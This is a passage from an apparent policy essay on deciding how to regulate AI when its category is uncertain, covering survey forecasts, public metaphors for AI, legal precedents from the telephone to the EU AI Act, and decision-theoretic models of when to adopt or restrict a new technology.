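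The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent to choose it if it doesn't. Her average forecast of the vote is:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 percent

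This is the best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as titotal says it does. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 10 percent, but neither figure is her probability of rapid progress.

After titotal and another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, raised the problem, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it is still unclear how the panelists understood the question. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and the description of the scenarios was more than three pages long.

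Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, replied that the error had no large effect on its main findings, each of which had other support. His reply seems fair, and the error doesn't affect the Richter question, which asked for probabilities directly. But the scenario question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, so readers were especially likely to quote it. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate, scorable question about the panel's votes.

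### How the public describes AI

The public's lower position on Silver's scale shows that people expect AI to have a smaller impact than experts do, but it doesn't show what kind of thing they think AI is. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) studied this more directly in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked more than 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and explain their choice. They removed 276 answers that seemed to be written by ChatGPT, leaving 11,790.

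A computer program grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god. Some loosely match the four categories experts usually propose. "Tool" fits the view of AI as a normal technology, and comparisons to a library or to a chef combining ingredients resemble Farrell and colleagues' view that AI reorganises what other people have produced. "Thief" has no obvious counterpart among the experts' categories.

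Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like each metaphor made AI seem. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "Teacher" counts as human-like, for example, because "he is a teacher" sounds more natural than "it is a teacher". Over the period, this measure rose by 34 percent, and a measure of the metaphors' warmth rose by 41 percent. Together, the metaphors and these measures explained about a fifth of the differences in how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it.

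This doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust, since people who already like AI may choose friendlier comparisons. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments that compared crime to a beast or a virus as evidence that metaphors change behaviour, but later replications found small effects or none. They asked people how AI *works*, so a person who answered "a library" was not necessarily predicting that AI would change society as libraries did. The answers also predate AI systems that can work on their own for hours, so people might choose different metaphors now.

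### Whether averaging opinions adds knowledge

A sceptic can object that averaging uncertain opinions doesn't create knowledge. If nobody knows whether AI will be able to keep improving itself, asking 339 people will not settle the matter. Averaging does reduce error, but only the part of it that the experts don't share. If each expert's typical error is σ, the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, and n experts answer, the average has an expected squared error of:

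σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the experts' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of 339 experts has a typical error about 5 percent as large as one expert's. If the correlation is 0.5, the figure is 71 percent, compared with 74 percent for an average of ten experts.

Experts on AI read many of the same papers and see the same products, so their errors are probably correlated. In spring 2026, the institute asked respondents to forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. All three groups' forecasts were probably too low, even though they agreed closely.

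The experts' 2025 forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also look too low. The median expert expected AI to solve 75 percent of the first three tiers by 2030. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra has already scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the fourth and hardest tier. However, experts could underestimate AI's capabilities and still be right about its impact on society.

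Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to the Richter question, but their agreement is weak confirmation for the same reason. The gap between their average levels fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. Both groups may have responded to better evidence, or the superforecasters may have deferred to the experts, whose earlier answers the institute had published.

Averaging opinions is also different from combining the evidence behind them. Suppose two experts each start at 50 percent on a claim, then each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises her probability to 70 percent. Their average is 70 percent. But someone who had both pieces should multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, which gives about 84 percent. If the experts had found the same evidence, 70 percent would be right. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled forecasts may not combine the experts' beliefs in the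 most accurate way.

The best defence of averaging is more modest. A minister who can't tell which expert is better will do at least as well on average, measured by squared error, if she uses the mean forecast instead of picking one expert at random. If the true figure turns out to be 50 percent of working hours, the experts who predicted 20 and 40 percent have squared errors of 900 and 100, an average of 500, while their mean forecast of 30 has a squared error of 400. The difference of 100 is the variance between the two forecasts, and it is the same whatever the true figure is. The mean is still too low in this example because both experts were too low.

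## Cases in which law had to classify a new technology

A court usually has to put a new technology in one category, whereas a forecaster can divide her probability among several. If a statute gives the Post Office control of telegraphs, a judge has to rule that a new device either is or is not a telegraph, even if the answer is uncertain. Legislators have more freedom, because they can create a new category or divide an old one. Courts or legislators have had to classify telephones, electronic cigarettes, gene-edited plants and general-purpose AI models.

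### The telephone as a telegraph

In 1869, the British Parliament gave the Postmaster General a monopoly on sending telegrams. Ten years later, private companies were opening telephone exchanges in London and Manchester. They needed the Post Office's permission only if the telephone counted as a telegraph rather than something new.

The telegraph and the telephone had a lot in common. According to the archives of BT, the British telephone company, the Edison Telephone Company demonstrated its telephone in September 1879 by fitting instruments to each end of an existing telegraph wire about 13 miles long. But a telegraph operator sent clicks in Morse code by interrupting the current, while the telephone carried a voice by an entirely different process. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had written a very general definition of the telegraph for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.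 He swore in an affidavit (*Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*) that he had never meant it to include the telephone.

In December 1880, two judges ruled that the telephone was a telegraph. According to a summary of *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*, the Telegraph Act 1869 covered "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by means of electric signals". The company argued that Parliament could not have meant to include a process that nobody knew about in 1869. The judges rejected this because they thought it would be absurd for a company's legal duties to depend on how its wires carried information.

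The telephone companies then operated under licences and paid the Post Office a tenth of their receipts. The Post Office took over the trunk lines in 1896 and almost all of the remaining private network in 1912. For years it was unclear whether the ruling applied outside the monopoly. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that in 1898 an MP asked whether any court had treated a telephone as a telegraph for other purposes. The minister could cite only the 1880 case, which was about the monopoly.

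Parliament could have reversed the ruling by amending the Act. But the Post Office earned money from the licences and later owned the network, so reversing it became more expensive each decade. Parliament did not open the national network to competition until the 1980s.

### Electronic cigarettes as tobacco products

In April 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused entry to a shipment of electronic cigarettes imported by the company NJOY. The agency classed them as unapproved drug-device combinations, which a company may not sell until it has shown that they are safe and effective. NJOY said they were tobacco products. The FDA had no power over ordinary tobacco products at the time, but Congress gave it that power two months later, so a new category became available during the dispute.

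In *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010), a federal appeals court sided with NJOY. Judge Stephen Williams's main opinion relied on a 2000 Supreme Court decision about cigarettes. The FDA had found cigarettes dangerous, so it would have had to ban them if they were drugs. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 and left tobacco on sale. The Supreme Court concluded that the FDA could not regulate tobacco products as drugs unless the seller made therapeutic claims.

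Williams applied this to electronic cigarettes because their nicotine came from tobacco plants and NJOY advertised "smoking pleasure" instead of help with quitting. He admitted that the earlier decision was "not crystal clear" about products other than cigarettes and smokeless tobacco. A concurring judge relied more on the 2009 Act's broad definition of tobacco products, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Sottera, Inc. v. FDA, et. al*.

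A company could change the legal classification of the same electronic cigarette from tobacco product to drug by advertising that it helped smokers quit. The classification had little to do with how electronic cigarettes affect people's health.

The FDA accepted the decision, but the 2009 Act automatically covered only cigarettes and a few similar products. To include electronic cigarettes, the agency had to issue a further rule, which did not take effect until August 2016. For more than five years, few federal rules applied to electronic cigarettes, even though they had a legal category. Some manufacturers later switched to synthetic nicotine, which does not come from tobacco, and in 2022 Congress extended the definition of a tobacco product to include nicotine from any source. FDA's *Tobacco Product Regulation* now lists electronic cigarettes among the products the agency regulates.

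The 2010 ruling was open to revision because it only upheld a preliminary injunction, and the FDA could still have tried to prove that NJOY was making therapeutic claims. Congress could also have moved electronic cigarettes into the drug category. But once millions of people were using them, treating them as drugs would have meant taking a popular product off the market rather than keeping a new one out, as it would have in 2009.

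### Gene-edited plants as genetically modified organisms

A 2001 European Union directive requires companies to get authorisation before releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs). It exempts plants that breeders have altered with older methods, such as exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool first described in 2012, lets breeders change DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. The directive had two categories for the resulting plants: regulated GMOs and exempt mutants.

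In July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-528/16 that the exemption did not cover methods that had appeared or mostly been developed since 2001. It reasoned that legislators had meant to exempt methods with a long safety record, and that the new ones might carry risks like those of moving genes between species. The court thus treated novelty as a reason for stricter rules, whereas the English judges of 1880 had considered the telephone's novelty irrelevant.

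*EU Trilogue Opens Regulatory Pathway For Plants Developed Using New Genomic Techniques* (Sørensen, 2026) describes how, as a result, a breeder who irradiated seeds and caused many unplanned mutations could avoid the GMO rules, while one who made a single planned change with CRISPR could not. The two might even produce the same DNA sequence, and then no laboratory test could tell the plants apart. A European Commission study concluded in 2021 that the law was no longer suitable for gene-edited plants.

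On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted a replacement, the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*, which divides these plants into two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with changes that could also arise in nature or by conventional breeding | All other plants made with the techniques that the regulation covers |
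| Before sale | Officials check that the plant meets the criteria, without assessing its risks | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | On seeds and other breeding material | On products too, as GMOs |
| Organic farming | Banned for now | Banned |

The criteria for category 1 include numerical limits. For example, a breeder who edits a plant's own DNA may insert or replace up to 20 nucleotides, the chemical "letters" of DNA, at any one place, and may make up to 20 changes for each copy of the plant's genome. That allows 40 changes in a plant with two copies and 120 in bread wheat, which has six.

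The new EU law on genomic plants will still regulate plants partly by how breeders made them, although The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that it will now judge them by their final characteristics. A gene-edited plant in category 1 needs a check and a special seed label, and organic farmers may not grow it. None of these rules apply to a conventionally bred plant with the same DNA. Legislators also excluded gene-edited plants that tolerate weedkillers from category 1, because they feared that farmers would use more weedkiller or that weeds would become resistant. They acknowledged that this could happen however breeders had produced the plants, but the exclusion applies only to gene-edited ones.

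According to the European Commission, the new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old GMO rules continue until then. The court's ruling will therefore have stood for ten years before the new rules replace it. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that even then there will be no equivalent route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

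Legislators made the new categories easier to revise. The Commission can change the numerical limits as scientists learn more about what happens in nature and in conventional breeding, but either the Parliament or the Council can block a change. The Commission must also report on how the law is working. If officials approve the first plant in 2028, the first report will be due between 2031 and 2035, and a full evaluation two to three years after that report.

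Withdrawing plants is harder than withdrawing a rule, because breeders can cross a category 1 plant with conventional varieties, and the offspring keep its status without another check. By the time of the full evaluation, the original plant's genes could be in many varieties on many farms.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose, meaning the use for which a company supplies them. It proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placing strict requirements on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Some other systems would only have to tell people they were dealing with AI, and most would have no new obligations.

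Classifying software by its intended purpose makes sense for a program that ranks job applications but works badly for a large language model, which can rank applications, write poems and find bugs in software. The developer could say it did not intend any high-risk use, while an employer who used the model to choose staff might know almost nothing about how the developer trained it.

The EU's draft AI Act classified AI systems by their purpose, which left a gap for models with many uses. That gap was no longer minor after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Legislators kept the categories based on purpose and added another for general-purpose models before adopting the Act in 2024. Developers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also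 test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

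Legislators used computation because developers can calculate it before releasing a model, and because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. But it is an imperfect measure of danger, because developers need less of it over time to reach the same capability. Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved every eight months. At that rate, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ operations to train in mid-2024 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in mid-2026, an eighth as much and well below the threshold.

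The Act allows for some of these problems. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the category. The Commission can also change the threshold or add other measures unless the Parliament or the Council objects, but abandoning the category would take a new law.

The obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. After two months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether the threshold covers the right models.

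### How metaphors affect policy

The 2021 draft treated AI much like other products that need safety checks. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas warns that this approach can miss risks that arise while a company is developing a model, as well as violations of people's rights that are hard to describe as harm to consumers.

"Product" is one of 55 analogies for AI that Maas collected. Others describe what AI is (a brain), how it works (a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a slave), what they use it for (a weapon) or what it does to society (a pollutant). He identifies five stages at which such comparisons can affect policy:

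- *Invention*: Some researchers argue that describing electric cars as "computers on wheels" helped to keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1.
- *Research on effects*: A comparison between software code and legal texts encouraged legal scholars to study how code affects society.
- *The political agenda*: Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines drew attention to the injuries these weapons cause. A similar approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
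- *Policymaking*: In early debates about nanotechnology, people compared it to asbestos and genetically modified organisms, which made some risks more prominent than others.
- *Legislation and court rulings*: Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a local dentist has been convicted of fraud. Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, generally protects online companies from liability for content provided by others. The company may be protected if a court compares the chatbot to a search engine, but if the court decides that the company helped to create the statement, the company is an "information content provider" and the dentist may be able to sue. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports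 Maas's view that treating companies as information content providers could threaten the future of many AI products.

This example shows that the choice of analogy can matter, but not that analogies determine how judges decide. The company will prefer the comparison to a search engine, and the dentist will prefer the comparison to a content provider. Each side, and the judge too, may choose an analogy to fit the result they want. The experiments on metaphors for crime also found only small or inconsistent effects.

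Some metaphors seem able to be wrong, though Maas argues that a metaphor can really only be more or less suitable for a purpose. In a copyright lawsuit he describes, artists called AI image generators "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures. If the models do not store such copies, which is a question of fact, the analogy is wrong in a way that matters to the case.

In a passage from *Structuring Techlaw* (2021) that Maas quotes, Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard warn that an analogy may solve an immediate problem but hide important differences in how a technology works or what it will later do. The telephone ruling may be an example. It settled who could run a network in 1880, but it also helped put a new industry under the control of its main competitor.

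### Rules for a technology and rules for a function or harm

Legislators can rely less on analogies by choosing carefully what a rule applies to. They can write a *technology-specific* rule, which names a technology or method, or a *technology-neutral* one, which names a function or harm. A ban on CRISPR-edited wheat would be technology-specific, while a ban on selling wheat that causes allergic reactions would be technology-neutral.

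A technology-specific rule is usually clearer. A breeder, for example, knows whether she has used CRISPR. But the rule can become outdated when people reach the same result in another way, as they did with synthetic nicotine. Legislators then have to amend it, which takes time but also makes them consider whether the old policy suits the new technology.

A rule based on function can cover new inventions without amendment. The 1869 definition covered the telephone, although nobody in Parliament had heard of one. This prevented a gap in the law, but it also extended a monopoly to a technology whose uses and economics Parliament had never considered. Such rules can still contain technical assumptions. The same definition refers to "electric signals", so a lawyer could have argued that it did not cover pulses of light in an optical fibre.

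Rules that prohibit a harm depend least on how a technology is classified. Fraud is illegal whether the criminal uses a letter, a telephone or an AI system, so prosecutors do not need to know what kind of technology AI is. However, such rules often take effect only after somebody has suffered the harm. That may be acceptable for a stolen deposit, but not for a disaster that kills thousands of people. To prevent a disaster, a government has to act on something it can observe earlier, such as a production method or the amount of computation, which again requires classification.

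The AI Act combines these approaches. Its rules for hiring software apply to a function, so they would still make sense if companies replaced language models with something else. Its computing threshold is tied to a particular technology and would then need revision. Legislators designed both mainly for systems that companies sell or offer to the public. If AI turns out to be self-improving, the most important system might be one that a laboratory uses only for its own research, and lawyers could dispute how much of the Act applies to it.

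### What the cases leave unknown

Like Rosenberg's inventions, these cases are a biased sample, so they cannot show how often the law misclassifies new technologies. People remember the telephone ruling partly because it sounds strange to call a telephone a telegraph. Court cases also overrepresent technologies that are hard to classify, because people rarely sue when the category is obvious. Even with a fair sample, measuring the error rate would require a standard for what counts as a mistake.

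No one can know, also, what would have happened if the authorities had chosen differently. Before the First World War, Britain had far fewer telephones per person than the United States, where private companies ran the network. The Post Office's control may be one reason, but Americans were also richer and had greater distances to cover. If the FDA had won in 2010, fewer teenagers might have started vaping, but more adults might have kept smoking. Historical records alone cannot show which effect would have been larger.

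Gene-edited plants may allow a better comparison. England passed a law in 2023 with lighter rules for many of them, while the EU will apply its old rules until July 2028. Researchers could compare how many new varieties breeders develop in each place. But many breeders want to sell in both markets, so the EU's rules may also discourage work in England. The comparison would then understate the effect of the EU's rules.

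## Choosing a policy before the category is known

Britain's telephone ruling of 1880 became more expensive to reverse as the Post Office took over the network. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described this kind of problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily control a technology in its early years, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, so many firms and users depend on it that controlling it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

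*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge's observation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Category uncertainty makes this worse. A government can write a tobacco law for electronic cigarettes without knowing how many people will take them up, but it can't tell which law they need if it doesn't know whether they will mainly be a recreational product or a way to quit smoking. Legislatures also tend to change laws more slowly than engineers change technologies, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls the "pacing problem".

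Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma was flexibility, which meant designing technologies so that people could correct them later. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) objects that designers need foresight to know what to make flexible. For example, an engineer who made early telephone exchanges easy to transfer between owners would have had to guess that ownership would become the problem. But some kinds of flexibility need little foresight, such as an expiry date on a law, which forces legislators to reconsider the law whatever has gone wrong with it.

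*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests studying early on which futures a technology might lead to and which rules people in those futures would accept. People were debating how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable accidents while engineers were still testing the cars. Such studies can identify more possible futures, but a government still has to choose a policy before it knows which one will happen.

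### A decision table

Suppose a new technology will turn out to be either ordinary or hazardous. A minister can wait and let it spread without special rules, restrict it now, or prepare to act later by funding inspectors and tests and securing emergency powers. The losses in the table are invented, and the expected losses are calculated using a 20 percent chance that the technology is hazardous.

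| Policy | Loss if ordinary | Loss if hazardous | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Restrict now | 20 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Build capacity | 4 | 40 | 11.2 | 30 |

If p is the probability of hazard, the expected losses are 100p for waiting, 20 − 10p for restricting the technology and 4 + 36p for building capacity. To minimize expected loss, a minister should wait if p is below about 6 percent, build capacity if it is between about 6 and 35 percent, and restrict the technology if it is higher.

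These thresholds are useful even to people who doubt that anyone can justify a precise probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for the gravest risks. If one minister puts the chance of hazard at 10 percent and another puts it at 30 percent, both should build capacity. They need to settle their disagreement only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

A minister who doesn't want to use probabilities can use *minimax regret*. A policy's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss she could have had in the same circumstances. If the technology is hazardous, the best policy loses 10 and waiting loses 100, so waiting has a regret of 90. She chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is restriction.

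Minimax regret protects her from a very bad mistake, but it would select restriction even if the chance of hazard were one in a million. Its choice can also depend on options she would never take. Suppose an adviser proposes subsidising the technology, which would gain 15 if the technology is ordinary and lose 200 if it is hazardous. At a 20 percent chance of hazard, this is the worst of the four policies, with an expected loss of 28. But adding it raises the best result for an ordinary technology to 15, so the largest regret of restriction rises from 20 to 35. The largest regret of building capacity is still 30, so minimax regret now selects building capacity instead.

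The table also shows how much research could be worth. If the minister could learn the category before choosing, she would lose nothing with an ordinary technology and 10 with a hazardous one. At a 20 percent chance of hazard, her expected loss would be 2. The best policy without the information has an expected loss of 11.2, so the information is worth 9.2.

Real tests are less reliable. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time for either kind of technology. If it indicates a hazard, the probability of a hazard rises to 50 percent and she should restrict. If it doesn't, the probability falls to just under 6 percent and she should wait. Her expected loss with the test is 8.8, so the test is worth only 2.4. Even that assumes the result arrives before she has to choose.

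### Option value, for and against waiting

*Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by the economist Claude Henry the same year introduced it into the economics of irreversible decisions.

The standard example is a forest that a government could clear for farming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clearing it is worth 10 units this decade and 60 afterwards. Keeping it is worth nothing this decade. Afterwards it is equally likely to be worth 100, if researchers find a valuable drug in its plants, or nothing. If the government has to decide once and for all, it should clear the forest, because 70 is more than the expected 50. But if it waits for the research, it can keep a valuable forest and clear a worthless one:

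0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80

Waiting is worth 10 units more than the best immediate decision. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the value of the option as this difference, and explains that it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the research were certain to be inconclusive, the government would give up 10 units of farming by waiting and gain nothing.

Irreversibility doesn't always make waiting the better choice. If clearing the forest were worth 40 this decade instead of 10, the government should clear it at once, since clearing now would yield 100 and waiting would yield 80. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher never denied this. The option value may also be small compared with other uncertainties. According to the OECD, a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that it mattered considerably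 less than ordinary uncertainty about what the forests were worth.

So far the irreversible act has been clearing the forest, which corresponds to releasing a new technology, such as a gene-edited plant that breeders then cross with others. But restrictions can be hard to reverse too. A firm can't recover money spent complying with a rule, and engineers may leave a field that a government has banned. "Waiting" can therefore mean either delaying a technology's release or delaying its regulation.

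Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) shows how the two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions". In his example, a policy to end emissions of a pollutant has an unrecoverable cost of 2 billion dollars. Each ton in the environment does 20 dollars of damage a year. In ten years people will learn whether that damage has fallen to 10 dollars or risen to 30, which are equally likely. The policy would prevent 2.5 billion dollars of expected damage, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours adopting it now.

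But a government that waits can drop the policy if the damage turns out to be low. Delay then saves an expected 1.33 billion dollars in costs and adds 1.24 billion in damage, so waiting is slightly better. This assumes that 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1 percent does, delay adds 1.49 billion dollars of damage, and the government should act at once. Pindyck attributes the change to greater irreversibility, though some of it must occur because a longer-lasting pollutant does more total damage.

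Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting in this example. If the future damage will be either 0 or 40 dollars a ton, the advantage of waiting rises from 0.09 to 0.51 billion dollars, even though the worst case is worse. The government would adopt the policy in the worst case anyway, so the benefit of waiting is the chance to avoid wasting 2 billion dollars on a harmless pollutant. But this holds only if the policy will still work in ten years, which Collingridge doubted.

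### When learning favours slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be of a kind that eventually causes a disaster, meaning it turns out to have seriously harmful uses. After a disaster, some industries will be unable to switch back, and they do more damage the more capable the technology is.

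Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40.

An industry should adopt the new technology once:

today's gain > (chance of a disaster this year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss if it can't)

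Industries with the least dangerous uses should switch to the new technology first. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because an industry that can't abandon it will do more damage as the technology improves.

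The size of this effect depends heavily on the numbers assumed. With a discount rate of 4 percent, a harm that starts at 1 unit a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of about 71 units (1 divided by 0.04 − 0.026). If it grows by 3.8 percent, the present value is 500. Benefits in the distant future also count for more when growth is faster, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little. But if the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, the paradox disappears and faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

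Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a transformative technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Industries where it could do more harm may even adopt it early, such as a social media company that profits from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A single tax on all users would slow adoption but not change which industries go first. A government could instead use a "regulatory sandbox", which lets industries with little potential for harm adopt freely and makes the others wait until a set date. The government would need some idea of the possible damage in each industry.

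Acemoglu and Lensman's model only partly helps a government that is unsure what kind of technology AI is. In the model, it is uncertain whether there will be a disaster, but the technology's growth rate is known, and the rival classifications of AI differ most on that rate. Acemoglu and Lensman also have to assume that growth stays below the discount rate, which excludes the 30 percent annual growth that Davidson considers possible.

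### When people learn only by using a technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and argues that many harms become visible only in use. Researchers in a laboratory can check whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but they can't observe how schools and students will change their behaviour after several years with it.

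Gans uses a model with two periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology brings benefits of 10 per period, that it does damage of 40 per period if it is harmful, and that there is a 26 percent chance that it is. For a single period it isn't worth using, because the expected damage is 10.4. But if everyone uses it in the first period, people will find out whether it is harmful, and if they can then abandon it, the expected result over both periods is:

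(10 − 10.4) + 0.74 × 10 = 7

Using the technology is worthwhile because the knowledge gained is worth more than the first period's small expected loss. If people can't abandon the technology, full adoption has an expected result of −0.8, but a partial rollout can still be worthwhile. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible uses tried, so adopting the technology for half of its uses gives a 50 percent chance of discovering the harm. If no harm has appeared, people then extend the technology to all uses. The expected result of this partial rollout is about 1.4.

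His conclusions about use in the first period depend on how people learn about the technology and whether they can reverse its adoption. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology even if she could learn nothing more about it.

| How people learn of harm | They can abandon the technology | They can't abandon it |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may adopt some |
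| In a laboratory, or with time | No change | Optimists should slow down; no change for pessimists |

Economists had already argued about this distinction in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, which is a reason to allow some drilling. But biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing it, and Fisher and Hanemann thought that most uncertainty about environmental damage could be reduced by this kind of research. Even where people have to act to learn, they thought, it matters how much action is needed, since a few exploratory wells may be enough.

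This also limits Gans's argument for faster adoption. If a trial in twenty schools reveals most of what a national rollout would, a government should run the trial. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans himself recommended small experiments rather than a pause, so that people could find harms while they could still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise suggest learning from early adoption in a few industries. The two models seem to conflict much less over pilots than over economy-wide adoption.

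However, small trials miss effects that appear only at scale. A few students with chatbots won't change how employers value a degree, but millions might. Gans's case is stronger for such harms.

How people learn about AI probably depends on what kind of technology it is. If it is a social technology, as Farrell and Shalizi think, many of its effects will come from how institutions respond, and people will discover them only by using it. If it is a self-improving agent, the greatest danger may arise inside a laboratory, and years of safe use in work such as accounting would reveal little about it. A government that doesn't know which kind of technology AI is therefore doesn't know how much it will learn from AI's use.

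Gans also considers ways to reduce the harm from mistakes. One is to fund several designs for a technology, even if a single design dominates the market, so that people have something to switch to. He cites Bryan's 2017 work on nuclear power, in which military needs shaped the early choice of reactors more than safety or efficiency did. Another is to prepare remedies in advance, such as better cybersecurity. In his model, such preparation makes learning by use less valuable, because harms that people discover late do less damage.

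### Testing a policy against many futures

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes *robust decision making*, a method developed at RAND, an American policy research organisation, for cases in which nobody can agree on the probabilities. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to address that weakness, and test it again. The aim is a policy that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

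The minister's analysts can apply the method to the earlier plan to build capacity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that preparation costs 4 units and that a hazardous technology then does 6 units of damage a month until the government stops it. If that takes six months, the total loss is 40, as in the decision table. The minister wants to keep the loss to 50 or less, but neither the monthly damage nor the delay is certain. So her analysts try every combination of whole numbers from 2 to 12 for the monthly damage and from 1 to 24 for the months of delay, which makes 264 futures.

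The plan meets the target in 92 of the 264 futures. It fails mainly when serious damage coincides with a slow response. The minister can't control the damage, but she might shorten the delay by asking Parliament for emergency powers in advance. If this costs 3 more units and halves every delay, the revised plan succeeds in 153 futures. The analysts can then look at the remaining 111 failures and decide whether another change would be worth its cost.

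Robust policies are often adaptive. The minister might begin with inspections, choose *signposts* for officials to monitor, and decide in advance what to do if one appears, such as restricting sales if inspectors find a certain number of serious accidents in a year. A signpost works best if it is discriminating evidence, and it has to appear early enough for the planned response to help. In the example, a warning that comes after eight months of damage at 6 units a month is too late for the original plan.

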